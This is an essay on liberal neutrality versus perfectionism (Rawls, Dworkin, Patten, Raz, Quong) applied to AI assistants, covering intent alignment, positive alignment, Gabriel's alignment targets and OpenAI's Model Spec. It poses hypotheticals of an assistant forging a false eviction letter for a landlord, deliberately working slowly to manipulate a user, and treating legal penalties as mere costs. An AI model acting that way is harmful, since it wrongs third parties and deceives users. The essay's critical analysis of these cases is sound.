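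In *Liberal equality: political, not erinaceous*, Clayton compares Dworkin's political morality to a branch of a tree that grows from the idea of an ethical life. ("Erinaceous" means like a hedgehog, after Dworkin's book *Justice for Hedgehogs*.) He compares Rawls's to a separate module, which people with different ethical views can each fit to their own. Dworkin could rightly reply that his account is very abstract and does not say which life meets the challenge, and his state would still not favour founders over novices. But he no longer had a justification independent of every view about living well.

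### Patten and the lacrosse players

Patten thinks a test of intentions permits too much, and he rejects neutrality of effect because it permits almost nothing. He defends his alternative, neutrality of treatment, by appealing to what he calls fair opportunity for self-determination. For Patten, self-determination means pursuing the conception of the good that one actually has, whether or not it is the best available.

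Patten starts from some neglected remarks by Rawls on taxes. Even when wealth is justly distributed, some citizens may want the government to provide extra things, and Rawls thought that those who benefit should pay for them. Patten imagines lovers of lacrosse who persuade their town to build an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes, while it builds nothing comparable for anyone else. When others complain, the town replies that the facility is open to all and that they need only take up lacrosse. Patten thinks this doesn't answer their complaint, because the town has taken money they could have spent on their own aims and spent it on someone else's.

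A special tax on lacrosse would be unfair too, even if the money went to schools, because it would make people pay extra towards a common purpose on account of the game they love. Patten's argument, then, is roughly this:

1. People have a strong interest in being able to pursue the conception of the good that they actually hold.
2. The state owes each of them a fair opportunity to do so.
3. Where shares are otherwise fair, the state denies some people this opportunity if it singles out a way of life for special help or special burdens.
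4. So the state has a reason, which other reasons can outweigh, to treat ways of life equally.

A perfectionist can answer that lacrosse is the wrong example, because nobody thinks it especially worthwhile. On this view, people steered by the state towards something better gain by the change and have nothing to complain of. Patten points out that some people never change. Suppose the state taxes darts to fund opera, and half the darts players become operagoers. The others pay the tax and keep playing, but there are fewer of them, so the pub takes down the board. The policy has made life worse for people whose way of life the state already considered inferior.

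This is a good objection to many such policies, but not to one that costs very little and helps many people. Patten agrees that a small grant might be justified if it saved opera from disappearing, though he thinks it would still be somewhat unfair. The state's reason to be neutral is stronger where religion, sexuality or family is at stake, because people find it especially hard to give up such commitments. Some perfectionists could accept all this, since few of them want the state to ignore fairness. Patten replies that they have not acknowledged a general, standing reason for neutrality that counts even when other reasons outweigh it.

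Patten's test is easy to apply to two rates of tax, but other cases need a baseline. Suppose a council has been sending its refuse lorries past the novice's convent at five every morning. It now spends £8,000 on thicker windows for the convent and offers nothing to the founder, whose office is on a quiet street. The council has treated the two unequally if the baseline is last week, since it has helped the convent and not the firm. But if the baseline is the time before the lorries came, the council has only undone a nuisance it caused, and the two are equal again. Patten's 2012 definition of neutral effects includes a baseline, but his definition of neutral treatment did not until he added one later. Most people would probably choose the earlier baseline here because they think the nuns had some claim to quiet in the first place, but the test itself provides no basis for that claim.

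De Vries (2020) makes a more general objection. He agrees that states cannot avoid giving some ways of life more advantages than others, but argues that trying to equalise these advantages, whether in resources or welfare, fails to respect citizens as moral equals. He would use lotteries in a limited range of cases. Patten admits that his view depends on a larger theory of justice, on which the state owes people fair shares of resources but is not responsible for how well each person does with them. Someone who thinks that justice requires more equal success will want the council to help the town's few cricketers find a game.

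### A moral demand on states

None of these philosophers thinks a state becomes neutral by having no moral views. Rawls derives neutrality from what citizens owe each other when they share power, and Dworkin at first derived it from equal concern. *Liberal neutrality on the good* describes other liberals who see it as a requirement of justice. Patten compares the neutral state to a country that stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. The country really is neutral in the quarrel, though its reason for staying out is not a neutral one. Some liberals, such as Charles Larmore, have tried to find neutral grounds for neutrality, but Patten thinks a liberal can do without them.

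These philosophers also hold that the state owes neutrality only to permissible conceptions of the good, so a man whose ideal is to rule over his neighbours cannot complain that the police favour the neighbours. Patten thinks the man would contradict himself by complaining, because he would be demanding the opportunity that he wants to deny them.

The demand for neutrality applies to the state. Rawls did not apply his principles of justice to the internal life of associations such as churches, though the law still protects their members. The novice's superior may tell her that obedience is the best life, provided she is free to leave. George Sher, a critic of neutrality, holds that governments have as much right as private individuals to promote the good. Patten disagrees because he thinks fairness gives governments a reason to stay neutral that does not apply to individuals in the same way.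 A government can tax and imprison people, and few of them can easily leave. A company that sells an assistant has no police, and the father can cancel his subscription. Anyone who applies these arguments to the company would have to show that it has comparable power over him, or that neutrality matters even without such power.

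## The perfectionist case against neutrality, for states and for assistants

Liberals who defend the neutral state think it can be neutral, at least in its reasons or in how it treats people. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz doubted this in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he argued that neutrality is hard even to define and that a good state would have other aims anyway. Some AI researchers now make a similar complaint about assistants that only follow instructions.

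### Helping, hindering and staying out

Raz's definition of neutrality is stricter than most. As Iwasa (2010) explains in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Raz counted someone as neutral between two parties only if they could affect how both fare, helped or hindered both to the same degree, and did so because the effect was equal. A shopkeeper who happens to sell the same amount of flour to two feuding families would not qualify, because the equal effect is not the reason for the sales. Raz also assumed that a neutral state would have to be neutral in its effects as well as in its treatment of people.

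Raz borrowed an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore. Two children are quarrelling, and each asks their father for support. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or gives both the same help. The father is neutral either way, and the younger child has good reason to feel cheated. Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different things, and that sometimes there is no reason to be neutral at all. Patten could accept this. He thinks the state owes people equal treatment where their shares are otherwise fair, and the younger child started at an unfair disadvantage in strength.

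It can also be unclear which course is neutral. Raz gave the example of Uruguay, which had no ties with Somalia or Ethiopia when they went to war with each other. Suppose Uruguay could have sold both countries a product that one had plenty of and the other lacked. If failing to help counts as hindering, Uruguay was hindering the country with the shortage and had to start supplying it to stay neutral. But most people would say that a country gives up its neutrality by sending military supplies to one side after the fighting starts.

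Wojciech Sadurski replied that whether staying out hinders a side depends on what that side could reasonably expect. Neither side went to war counting on Uruguay's help, so Uruguay hindered neither by staying out. Iwasa objects that reasonable people can have different expectations in the same situation. Sadurski's test seems to work well enough for Uruguay, but not for an opera house that has received a state grant since 1920. The opera house expects the grant because it has always received it, so under the test, ending any favour the state has done for long enough would count as hindrance.

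A country might also refuse to sell weapons to either side but keep selling food to one of them. Raz called this narrow neutrality, because it covers only what the two sides want because they are at war. Comprehensive neutrality covers everything that could affect the result, including food. Raz thought neutrality between ways of life had to be comprehensive, since people use everything they have in trying to live well. A new motorway, for example, speeds up the founder's deliveries but does little for the novice.

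Sadurski thought one could usually tell which resources matter to a given ideal. If an atheist state stops a man from becoming a priest, better sports grounds will not compensate him, and the state can be neutral about the priesthood without working out what everyone gains from sport. Iwasa objects that allowing him to become a priest is not neutral towards people who want to live in an atheist community. But their ideal depends on controlling how other people live, and defenders of neutrality do not promise to accommodate it.

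Raz's definition measures help and hindrance by degree, which suggests that neutrality comes in degrees too. A state that taxes two rival pastimes at 15 and 16 per cent seems closer to neutral than one that taxes them at 15 and 25. Yet Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can approximate neutrality, and adds an argument of his own. Suppose two citizens want different amounts of something, –4 units and 6. The state can provide 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants 1, no amount is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the three distances nearly equal, but it would be far from what anyone wants. The argument assumes that everyone must get the same amount, as with a limit on street noise. An assistant can write forty emails for the founder and none for the father, so it avoids this particular problem.

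### Why Raz wanted the state to support good options

Raz was still a liberal. He thought that personal autonomy, being the author or part author of one's own life, was central to living well in modern societies. In Marshall's interview *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, Raz's critic Jonathan Quong says that autonomy, on Raz's view, requires the mental abilities to understand one's choices, an adequate range of different options, and independence, which means freedom from coercion and manipulation. Raz added that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so a man who freely decides to cheat at cards for a living gains nothing from having chosen it himself.

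Good options usually depend on other people. A novice needs an order, a superior and neighbours who understand what a vow is, and a founder needs investors and company law. *A Critique of Raz's Liberal Perfectionism* describes Raz as agreeing with the communitarians that people need society even to learn what is good. If the practices behind an option die out, everyone loses that option. Raz thought a strictly neutral state would put many cherished parts of its culture at risk.

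Raz held that citizens owe one another the conditions for autonomy, including an adequate range of good options, and that the government may carry out this duty for them. *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism* (Billingham, 2017) gives subsidies, public parks and protection of cultural heritage as examples. The government may not use force for this purpose, because Raz accepted the harm principle, which allows coercion only to prevent harm. It may tax casinos but not imprison gamblers, since prison would take away their good options along with the bad ones. Raz also thought there were many good ways of life that no one person could combine, so his state would have no reason to move people from one good life to another. According to a memoir published by the British Academy, he eventually distanced himself from the label "perfectionism".

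Dworkin also wanted the state to keep options open when he defended wild land against developers, but his argument did not require the options to be good. Raz's does, so a government acting on it has to decide which options are good. It is also a better argument for an adequate range of options than for any particular grant. A town with a choir, a theatre and a brass band might have enough good options without an opera house.

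### Power, respect and the self

Many people think opera is better than darts but do not want a government to act on that view, because they fear what else such a government would do. George Sher responded to this fear in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing the abuse of state power. For example, a government could fund opera while obeying its courts, or rig an election while staying neutral about opera. This is a fair answer to the fear of abuse, but it does not answer Rawls, who thought that citizens owe one another reasons they can share even when nobody is abusing power.

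Steven Wall, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on perfectionism, thinks defenders of neutrality overvalue agreement. He also questions whether a state disrespects people by favouring a better way of life. Suppose it sends the founder a leaflet explaining why long hours are bad for her. This is respectful if respecting her means respecting her ability to weigh reasons, but it may be insulting if respecting her means respecting the views she has reasonably arrived at and built her identity around. This second idea of respect protects only commitments that are central to who she is, so the state could still discourage her from, for example, eating lunch at her desk.

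Wall has proposed a limited kind of neutrality that a perfectionist can accept. When people in a society hold several ideals that reason cannot rank, a state that promotes the good should support them all equally. This neutrality might apply to the lives of the founder, the novice and the father, but not to the gambler's if his life really is worse. How much it differs from liberal neutrality in practice depends on how many ways of life people can rank.

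In *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), Michael Sandel objected that Rawls's veil of ignorance presupposed a self that exists apart from its commitments and can adopt or abandon them. The novice does not see her faith that way. She did not choose God from a range of options, and she is not sure who would be left to do the choosing without her faith.

Rawls replied in *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical* that imagining oneself behind the veil is like playing Monopoly, which does not commit the players to believing that they are landlords. That seems right, because the novice can use the veil as a test of fairness without thinking that she has no commitments. She might have more reason to complain about an assistant that treats her vocation as a preference than about the veil.

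### Quong's objections

Quong's *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011) accuses Raz's kind of perfectionism of being both manipulative and paternalistic. He restated the argument about manipulation in a symposium in the Belgrade journal Filozofija i društvo (2014). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People pursue the good autonomously only if they are independent.
2. Coercion and manipulation both undermine independence.
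3. Taxes and subsidies that are meant to encourage good lives are manipulative.
4. So if Raz's concern for autonomy rules out coercing people into good lives, it also rules out these taxes and subsidies.

The third premise is surprising because a cheaper ticket does not look like manipulation. Quong adapts an account from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which one person manipulates another if he tries to subject them to his will by putting them in a situation they would rationally like less than a morally acceptable status quo. Suppose the state takes £30 from the father and uses it to cut the price of an opera ticket from £90 to £60. He could have spent the £30 on anything, but now he can get it back only by going to the opera, so he would rationally prefer to have kept it.

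Quong defines paternalism by its motive. A person acts paternalistically by trying to improve someone's life because of a negative judgment about that person's ability to manage it. Billingham repeats one of Quong's examples, in which a woman offers to take her boyfriend to his favourite restaurant if he finishes his conference paper. She expects him to watch football otherwise. She doesn't force him to do anything, and he may enjoy the dinner, but her offer is still paternalistic.

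Quong thinks most perfectionist policies are like the dinner. If citizens have their fair share of money and want to go to the opera, they can buy tickets. A state that subsidises the tickets anyway presumably thinks that people would otherwise spend their money badly. If the problem is that some people are unjustly poor, the state could give them cash instead. Quong thinks it is wrong to treat competent adults this way without strong enough reasons.

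In the interview with Marshall, Quong argues that manipulation poses a dilemma for Raz. Suppose a government could hypnotise people so that they never even considered bad options, such as Michael Bay films. Nobody would go to prison or lose a good option, so Raz's argument against imprisoning the gambler would not apply. Raz could object that hypnosis destroys independence, but Quong thinks that if Raz takes independence that seriously, he must also give up many subsidies. Autonomy therefore supports either much less perfectionism or much more illiberal interference than Raz wanted.

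Perfectionists have several answers, and Billingham thinks the best of them succeed. Quong defines manipulation by comparing the subsidy with a morally acceptable status quo. Raz could reply that the status quo is unacceptable if citizens have failed to give one another enough good options. In that case, the father has no more claim to keep his £30 than to keep the money that pays for the courts.

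This works only if the subsidy is needed for some reason other than people choosing badly. Billingham suggests that a good range of options may itself be a public good, which markets undersupply even when everyone acts sensibly. Imagine that a town's residents all value having a theatre, a chess club and a convent nearby, but each reasonably spends most evenings at the cinema. The other places close, and no resident could have saved them by spending her own money differently. A subsidy would then correct for the combined effect of everyone's choices without implying that anyone had chosen badly.

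Billingham also discusses the view that paternalism is wrong only when it fails to respect people's autonomy, so a policy that protects their autonomy is harmless. Quong objects that this relies on a disputed idea of the good life. But a perfectionist never agreed to avoid disputed ideas, so Quong is assuming part of what he has to prove. The answer about public goods is better, because it accepts his definitions and still allows some subsidies. It is harder to say how many. Quong thinks very few of the usual candidates are public goods, and the perfectionist would have to argue the point for each theatre separately.

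### An assistant that aims at flourishing

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make a complaint about AI that resembles Raz's about the state. Some of them work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare alignment research to twentieth-century psychology, which learned a lot about mental illness but much less about living well. They argue that most alignment work teaches models what to avoid. A model can follow every safety rule and still flatter its users or waste their time.

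They reject the ideal of a "neutral agent" that does no observable harm and acts only on instructions. They point out that a good physician promotes health rather than merely carrying out the patient's orders. They also think that talk of safety hides moral choices. Few people object when a model refuses to help build a bomb, but the same model may help make a factory farm more efficient, and that is a moral choice too. They accept that an AI must first be able to do what people intend, since otherwise it could hardly pursue anything as complicated as their flourishing.

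Positive alignment means developing AI that remains safe and actively supports human and ecological flourishing. Developers would remove toxic training texts and also choose texts for their moral depth. An assistant could use its memory to give a user's long-term projects priority over impulsive requests. Its proponents decline to choose between theories of well-being, and say that a flourishing life may include struggle and even suffering.

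They also require that users set their own goals. A user may authorise an assistant to bring her everyday actions into line with what she wants on reflection, which they call "consented guidance". They call it "technocratic imposition" if someone else defines or enforces those goals for her. People who just want an assistant that follows instructions should be able to have one.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) criticize the same view for a different reason. They argue that a record of someone's preferences mixes what the person values with habit, addiction and social pressure. The record looks the same whether someone puts work before family out of ambition or because of pressure from others. The father has accepted every promotion for ten years, so an assistant that had learned only from that record would write another acceptance letter.

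They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that separate values such as love and responsibility from tastes, fads and addictions, and that record why a person holds those values. With such a model, an assistant might learn that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, and does not especially want to live as long as possible. They admit that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

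They want the institutions around the AI, including companies and markets, to work with thick models too. A social media platform turns a user's wish for meaningful connection into a count of daily active users, and then into quarterly revenue. An AI that served the platform's intentions perfectly would make this worse.

Edelman and colleagues deny imposing any vision of flourishing. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits what can count as a sentence without determining what people say. The proposal is less neutral than this comparison suggests. Dworkin's television watcher loves his way of life but can hardly defend it. Classifying this love as a taste means taking his conception of the good less seriously than the scholar's, while classifying it as a value because he says so makes the model less able to separate values from tastes.

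### Who authors the goals?

If users set their own goals, positive alignment may just be a more attentive way of serving their intentions. The three users' cases seem to support this. The founder has told her assistant that she wants fifty employees, and when she starts redesigning the logo at midnight, it mentions that the letter to investors is due in the morning. The father has asked his assistant to get him out of the office by four. When he asks for help with a new report at ten to four, it reminds him of the time. The novice asks her assistant to stop offering her choices about how to spend her free hour, and it stops.

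An assistant that met Christiano's definition could do all of this, because each of them wants it. Perhaps many existing assistants would do only what the latest message asked. But that would be a fault in how they serve intentions, and we could correct it without a theory of flourishing.

The difference is greater with a fourth user, the gambler, who has thought hard about his life, concluded that gambling is the best thing in it, and wants help with his betting. Laukkonen and colleagues reject the idea that an AI should satisfy preferences whether or not they are appropriate. But they would also let him choose an assistant that simply follows instructions, which would give him his betting plan. Their perfectionism then only determines the default, the assistant he gets if he does not choose. Raz's state is rather similar, since it leaves the gambler free to gamble but spends its money on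 the theatre.

Perfectionism also remains in how they would measure success. They suggest tracking whether users feel more autonomous, competent and connected to others, as early signs of later well-being. They would also check whether an assistant teaches people to do a task themselves, or at least to supervise it expertly. But the founder wants to delegate letters to investors rather than learn to write them. The measures suit the novice even less, because she is trying to decide less for herself. Her measured autonomy might fall just when she feels she is making progress.

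If we say her autonomy is intact because she chose obedience freely, then whatever she freely chooses for herself satisfies the measure, and the assistant is back to serving her intentions. The measure can guide the developers beyond that only if it ranks some freely chosen lives as less successful than others.

The condition of authorship is not neutral either. It closely resembles Raz's idea of being the author of one's own life, and the novice might say that God is the author of hers. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individuals to be able to set an assistant's goals, which would allow her order to provide one that praises obedience. But suppose that after six months she asks this assistant for a train timetable so that she can leave, and her order wants it to persuade her to stay. Laukkonen and colleagues ask who has the standing to define flourishing, but leave the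 question open. They do say that AI should be anchored to values that leave room for liberty and pluralism, which is a reason to give her the timetable. That reason is itself liberal, and they acknowledge that no call for alignment can come from a "view from nowhere".

### Nudges

A nudge steers people towards a choice without forbidding any other. The father's reminder at ten to four is a nudge, and it passes both of Quong's tests. He wants the reminder, so it isn't manipulation. He also asked for help because he judged his own willpower to be lacking, and the company that built the assistant made no such judgment about him.

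Suppose the company makes its assistant suggest every Sunday that hard-working users ring a friend. The founder has not asked for this. The company wants to improve her life and expects her to neglect her friends without a reminder, so the nudge is paternalistic by Quong's definition, even though the company has never met her and is judging users in general. It is harder to call the nudge manipulative, because she can ignore one sentence and the company has not taxed her to pay for it. But if the assistant deliberately worked slowly on Sundays until she gave up and rang someone, the nudge would be manipulative as well, because she would clearly prefer an assistant that didn't do this.

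The answers that support a perfectionist state give less support to the company. Raz's reply about the status quo depends on duties that citizens owe one another and that the government carries out for them. A software company has no obvious share in those duties. Laukkonen and colleagues describe widely used AI systems as a kind of infrastructure, which perhaps gives their makers some public responsibilities. But people mostly want infrastructure to work for everyone, and few would want its provider to advise them about their friendships.

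The argument from public goods gives stranger results. If convents are closing, the company could nudge some founders towards taking vows so that the option survives for other people. This would not be paternalistic, because it would not be for the founders' own good, but they would have even more reason to complain, since the assistant they pay for would be used for other people's benefit. The company could better protect the option by making the assistant as well informed about monastic life as it is about sales, which would keep a good range of options open without steering anyone.

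Some nudges rely on judgments that are much less controversial than a ranking of founders and novices. In the symposium in Filozofija i društvo, Andrew Lister argues that reasonable people can agree on some particular judgments, such as that crack cocaine addiction is bad, partly because it damages the ability to recognise and act on reasons. A company might likewise warn people who had started using its assistant compulsively. Quong doubts that anyone could survey every reasonable view to confirm such an agreement. Requiring that survey seems too demanding for a warning that people can dismiss, though Quong's objection would be stronger if the company locked them out.

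The comparison with a physician is also weaker than it first appears. Quong describes a doctor who takes charge at the scene of an accident. The bystanders should do as she says, because they owe help to the injured and she knows how to give it. He contrasts her with an aunt who knows that her nephew would be better off learning chess than watching repeats of his favourite sitcom. That knowledge gives her no authority over how he spends his evenings. An assistant that knows what would make the founder happier is in the aunt's position. Laukkonen and colleagues partly accept this, because they think the client of a doctor or lawyer should keep the final choice. But the founder wanted only a sales plan and had not sought advice about happiness, as a client has usually sought the professional's advice.

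## Neutral about the good life, or also about right and wrong?

The founder, the novice, the father and the gambler all want help with their own lives, and an assistant can serve any of them without wronging anybody else. Liberals have such cases in mind when they call for neutrality. They limit it to permissible conceptions of the good, and the state takes sides against anyone who goes past that limit, using police and courts. Intent alignment has no such limit, so an intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants whether that is writing a birthday poem or forging a will.

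### The landlord

A fifth user owns a house divided into four flats. The couple on the top floor, who have a baby, have eleven months left on their lease, and he could let their flat to someone else for £400 more a month. Suppose the law requires a court order to remove them early, and no court would grant one. He asks his assistant to write to them, falsely claiming that the council has condemned the building. He also asks for a schedule of drilling from six every morning and a message booking a locksmith for the weekend the couple will be away.

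A liberal state has no objection to the landlord's conception of the good, whether he wants the extra £4,400 for a boat or for the roof of a monastery. But the couple have a right to stay, so the state will fine him and let them back in. On Rawls's view, a judge does not have to weigh the boat against the baby's sleep, because the landlord would be in the wrong even if he gained far more than the couple lost.

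An assistant that is only intent-aligned writes the letter, and a competent one includes a convincing reference number. It might tell its user that the fine could exceed £4,400, since he would want to know that, but if he has already considered the fine, it moves on to helping with the locksmith. Refusing would make it less aligned by Christiano's definition. It helps him as readily as it helps the landlord next door, who wants to get a boiler repaired.

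Christiano defined a property without saying that companies should sell assistants that have no other. Rawls held that private people have a duty to support just institutions, so a liberal would want a human secretary to refuse to write the landlord's letter, and would need some reason to expect less of the assistant. Someone might argue that stopping bad landlords is the state's job, and that nobody expects a typewriter to refuse to print a lie. But the assistant, unlike a typewriter, comes up with the reference number. Someone might also object that an assistant that policed its users would be doing a judge's work without hearing the other side. This is a reasonable worry about doubtful cases, but it is less convincing about a letter that the landlord himself describes as false.

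The assistant is also not neutral between the landlord and the couple, because it helps him against them. The couple could use the same assistant to draft an excellent complaint, but it would then be neutral only in the way that an arms dealer who sells to both armies is neutral. They would also already be out of their home when they wrote the complaint.

One could avoid this result by counting the company that made the AI as its principal. If the company opposes unlawful evictions, an AI that refuses the landlord does what its principal wants. But this protects the couple only while the company opposes such evictions, and a company that also rented out flats might not oppose them.

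### The lawyer who serves any client

Lawyers have long had to defend a similar role. On one common account, a lawyer is a neutral partisan. She is partisan because she pursues her client's aims as far as the law allows, and neutral because she is not morally responsible for those aims. Stephen Pepper (1986), in *The Lawyer's Amoral Ethical Role*, gave the role a moral defence, which runs roughly as follows:

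1. The law is a public good that is meant to increase people's autonomy, for example by letting them make wills and form companies.
2. It is morally good to increase people's autonomy.
3. In a society with as much law as the United States, people often need a lawyer to use it.
4. If lawyers turned away lawful projects that they thought immoral, people's autonomy would depend on the consciences of lawyers.
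5. So a lawyer does right to help with whatever is lawful.

Pepper also appealed to equality and diversity. A client's access to the law should not depend on which lawyer she happens to meet, and people with unusual plans would probably suffer most if it did. Legislatures and courts, unlike an individual lawyer, answer to the public for the limits they set. So "amoral" describes how the lawyer treats her client's aims, but Pepper's reasons for the role are moral, as are liberal reasons for a neutral state.

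Pepper's lawyer helps only with what is lawful, so she would not write the landlord's letter. She would help him end the tenancy lawfully in eleven months, even if the couple had nowhere to go. The human role closest to the assistant's is therefore already stricter than pure intent alignment.

Pepper saw a serious problem with this limit. American lawyers learn "legal realism", which encourages them to think of law as a prediction of what courts will do, and of penalties as costs. Suppose the landlord asks such a lawyer about the locksmith. She might reply that one tenant in ten sues and the usual award is £3,000, so changing the locks will cost him £300 on average and bring in £4,400. The penalty is then a business expense, and the law no longer limits what he does. Pepper's most promising remedy was a "moral dialogue", in which the lawyer tells her client what she thinks of the plan. An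 assistant could also tell its user what it thinks, but it could do the lawyer's calculation in a second, so a company that tells it to "stay within the law" should make sure it doesn't treat penalties as just another expense.

In *The Lysistratian Prerogative*, David Luban (1986) replied that Pepper gave autonomy too much weight. It may be good that the landlord makes his own decisions, but it does not follow that what he decides is good, or that anyone should help him do it. The title refers to Aristophanes' play *Lysistrata*, in which the women of Greece refuse to sleep with their husbands until the men end a war. Luban thought lawyers could likewise withhold their services. He cites a biography of Abraham Lincoln by Lincoln's law partner, in which Lincoln turns down a winnable claim for six hundred dollars against a widow with six children and advises the client to make the money some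 other way.

Pepper feared that lawyers who refused lawful work would end up ruling everyone else. Luban pointed out that people constantly face informal obstacles to their plans because others won't cooperate. They often foresee this and drop an idea before seriously considering it, but nobody would say that their friends rule them.

Both men's worries become more serious when an AI assistant takes the lawyer's place. A client whom one lawyer turns away can try another, but one company's policy could turn away millions of people at once. On the other hand, the landlord used to need a secretary to type the letter and an agent to deliver it, and either might have refused. An assistant that never refuses removes both obstacles. Barak had the same fear about governments that replace their employees with obedient machines.

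Pepper and Luban would both want an assistant to refuse to write the false letter. Pepper's assistant would help with the lawful eviction, perhaps after mentioning the baby, while Luban's might decline. Pepper seems to have the better case on the eviction, at least where the law is decent and a few companies supply most of the assistants, because a refusal from one of them is closer to denying someone access to the courts than to a friend's disapproval.

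The low price of an assistant also strengthens Pepper's argument. He had to answer the objection that only people with money can afford a lawyer, and Luban doubted that anyone should have this "first-class citizenship" while others go without. A cheap assistant can tell the couple about their rights as fully as it tells the landlord about his.

Luban's approach would also demand more judgement from an AI assistant. He did not want lawyers to abandon their clients whenever they felt uneasy. He thought two defence lawyers had strong reason to keep secret where their client had hidden his victims' bodies. But he saw no strong reason for another lawyer, who was defending an injury claim, to stay silent when a medical report showed that the man suing had a potentially fatal aneurysm he did not know about. An assistant would need to know much more than the statutes to tell these cases apart.

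### Six things an AI could align with

In 2020 Gabriel listed six targets that developers might choose for an AI. He was thinking mainly of one person using one AI. The landlord's letter shows how the AI would act differently depending on the target.

| Target | What the AI does | What happens to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the landlord literally tells it to do | It writes the letter, even with a mistake in his wording that gives him away |
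| Expressed intentions | What he means it to do | It corrects the mistake and writes the letter |
| Revealed preferences | What his behaviour shows that he prefers | It writes the letter if he has usually put rent before scruples |
| Informed preferences | What he would want if he were rational and informed | It writes the letter if he would still want it after learning about the fine |
| Interest or well-being | What is objectively best for him | It depends on whether cheating people is bad for the cheat |
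| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | It refuses if society's definition counts, and perhaps not if his does |

The first five targets all concern the landlord, so the couple affect the decision only if he cares about them or if wronging them is bad for him. Better information will not necessarily protect them. Gabriel cites Hume's view that a fully informed person can reason perfectly well towards any end, including a cruel one. Aiming at people's real interests offers more protection, since an AI that cared about everyone's interests would be less likely to hurt anybody. But as Gabriel observes, stealing may be in someone's interest without that person being entitled to steal.

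He therefore concludes that there may be reasons to limit what users can have an AI do, however well it follows their intentions. He prefers to align AI with principles, because a principle can combine a user's directions with fixed constraints. His examples include John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which Raz also accepted, and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which rank not harming human beings above obeying them. Principles can also cover matters that no user cares about, such as the welfare of animals or of people not yet born.

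Some of Gabriel's limits are not liberal. He worries about users who harm themselves as well as those who harm others, and suggests a rough condition for acceptable AI: it should not act against human interests. The gambler could accept Mill's principle, which leaves him alone, but under this broader condition the AI might not help him with his betting plan. A company that wanted to copy the liberal state would adopt the limit that protects the couple and think hard before adding one that protects the gambler from himself.

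Gabriel thinks developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than for the one true moral theory to build into AI. Rawls approached the constitution of a state in much the same way.

### What to tell the tenants

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling make the same two complaints about aligning AI with human intentions and about a popular alternative, making AI helpful, honest and harmless.

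They first argue that such formulas are incomplete because they give too little guidance to AI systems that work in many settings and deal with several parties. Suppose the landlord installs an assistant to run the building. He wants the heating at 16 degrees, the couple want it at 21, and all three give the assistant instructions. "Do what your principal wants" does not settle the temperature until somebody decides who the principal is, which is most of what is in dispute.

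Gabriel and Keeling also think the usual justification is of the wrong kind, because nobody has tried to justify the AI's behaviour to the people it affects. If the couple ask why an assistant helped to evict them, "the landlord wanted it to" explains what happened but gives them no reason to accept it. Gabriel and Keeling think this matters especially in societies where people hold different beliefs about value. They propose that AI should follow principles produced by a fair process.

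The complaint resembles Rawls's argument about legitimacy, but Rawls was writing about coercion by the state. A private helper does not usually owe outsiders an explanation. If the founder's assistant writes such a good sales plan that a rival firm closes, the rival is not owed an explanation, but the couple are, because the landlord is violating their rights. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing something about justice. So the demand for justification seems right when an assistant helps to wrong someone or works for several people at once, but too strong if it covers everyone the assistant affects.

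A fair process might also choose a rule close to intent alignment. People who did not know whether they would be landlords or tenants could well agree that assistants should do what users want within the law. The couple would then have a reason to put up with assistants that help landlords, but an assistant following this rule would still not write the landlord's letter.

### OpenAI's five values

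On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models have to understand human intentions and values to judge well when their instructions don't cover a situation. Faithfulness to intent is still the "foundation", according to a statement in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who in the landlord's case live on the top floor.

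Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. An earlier version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), already called human safety and human rights "paramount" to the company's mission and set out "red-line principles" to protect them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged. But he criticized OpenAI's account of the rules that no user can override, because it now emphasizes "violating applicable laws" more and preventing physical harm less. A model that followed these rules would presumably refuse to write the landlord's letter, though OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

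The drilling is a harder case if local rules allow noisy work from six in the morning. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model needs "explicit and specific" permission before it causes side effects that are worse for other people than social norms allow. Users can now override this principle, which they could not do in the August version. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may make little practical difference. The permission apparently comes from the user, so as far as this principle goes, the landlord can consent to the noise on behalf of the people who will hear it.

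Broadly, this assistant is much closer to the liberal state than to pure intent alignment. Users can pursue their own ideas of a good life, but some limits apply regardless of what they want. Like a liberal government, OpenAI is reluctant to judge people's aims by its own view of what is good.

The resemblance is weaker in the details, because liberals limit people's freedom by what they owe one another, which is not the same as avoiding harm. When the founder's sales plan closes a rival firm, she harms its owner, perhaps more than the landlord harms the couple, but she doesn't wrong the owner. An assistant that literally minimised harm would have to discourage her. OpenAI can avoid this by reading "harm" as wrongful harm, but then it needs a view about justice to decide which harms are wrongful.

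Some of the values also concern the good life. Supporting human agency means helping people become better able to choose and act for themselves. 日本時事新聞 reports that models should encourage users to be involved with the people around them, within the users' own goals. But the novice hopes to make fewer choices, and the founder may not want to hear about her friends. Since the new guidance on agency consists of defaults, they can probably ask the model to stop, so the assistant is only mildly perfectionist.

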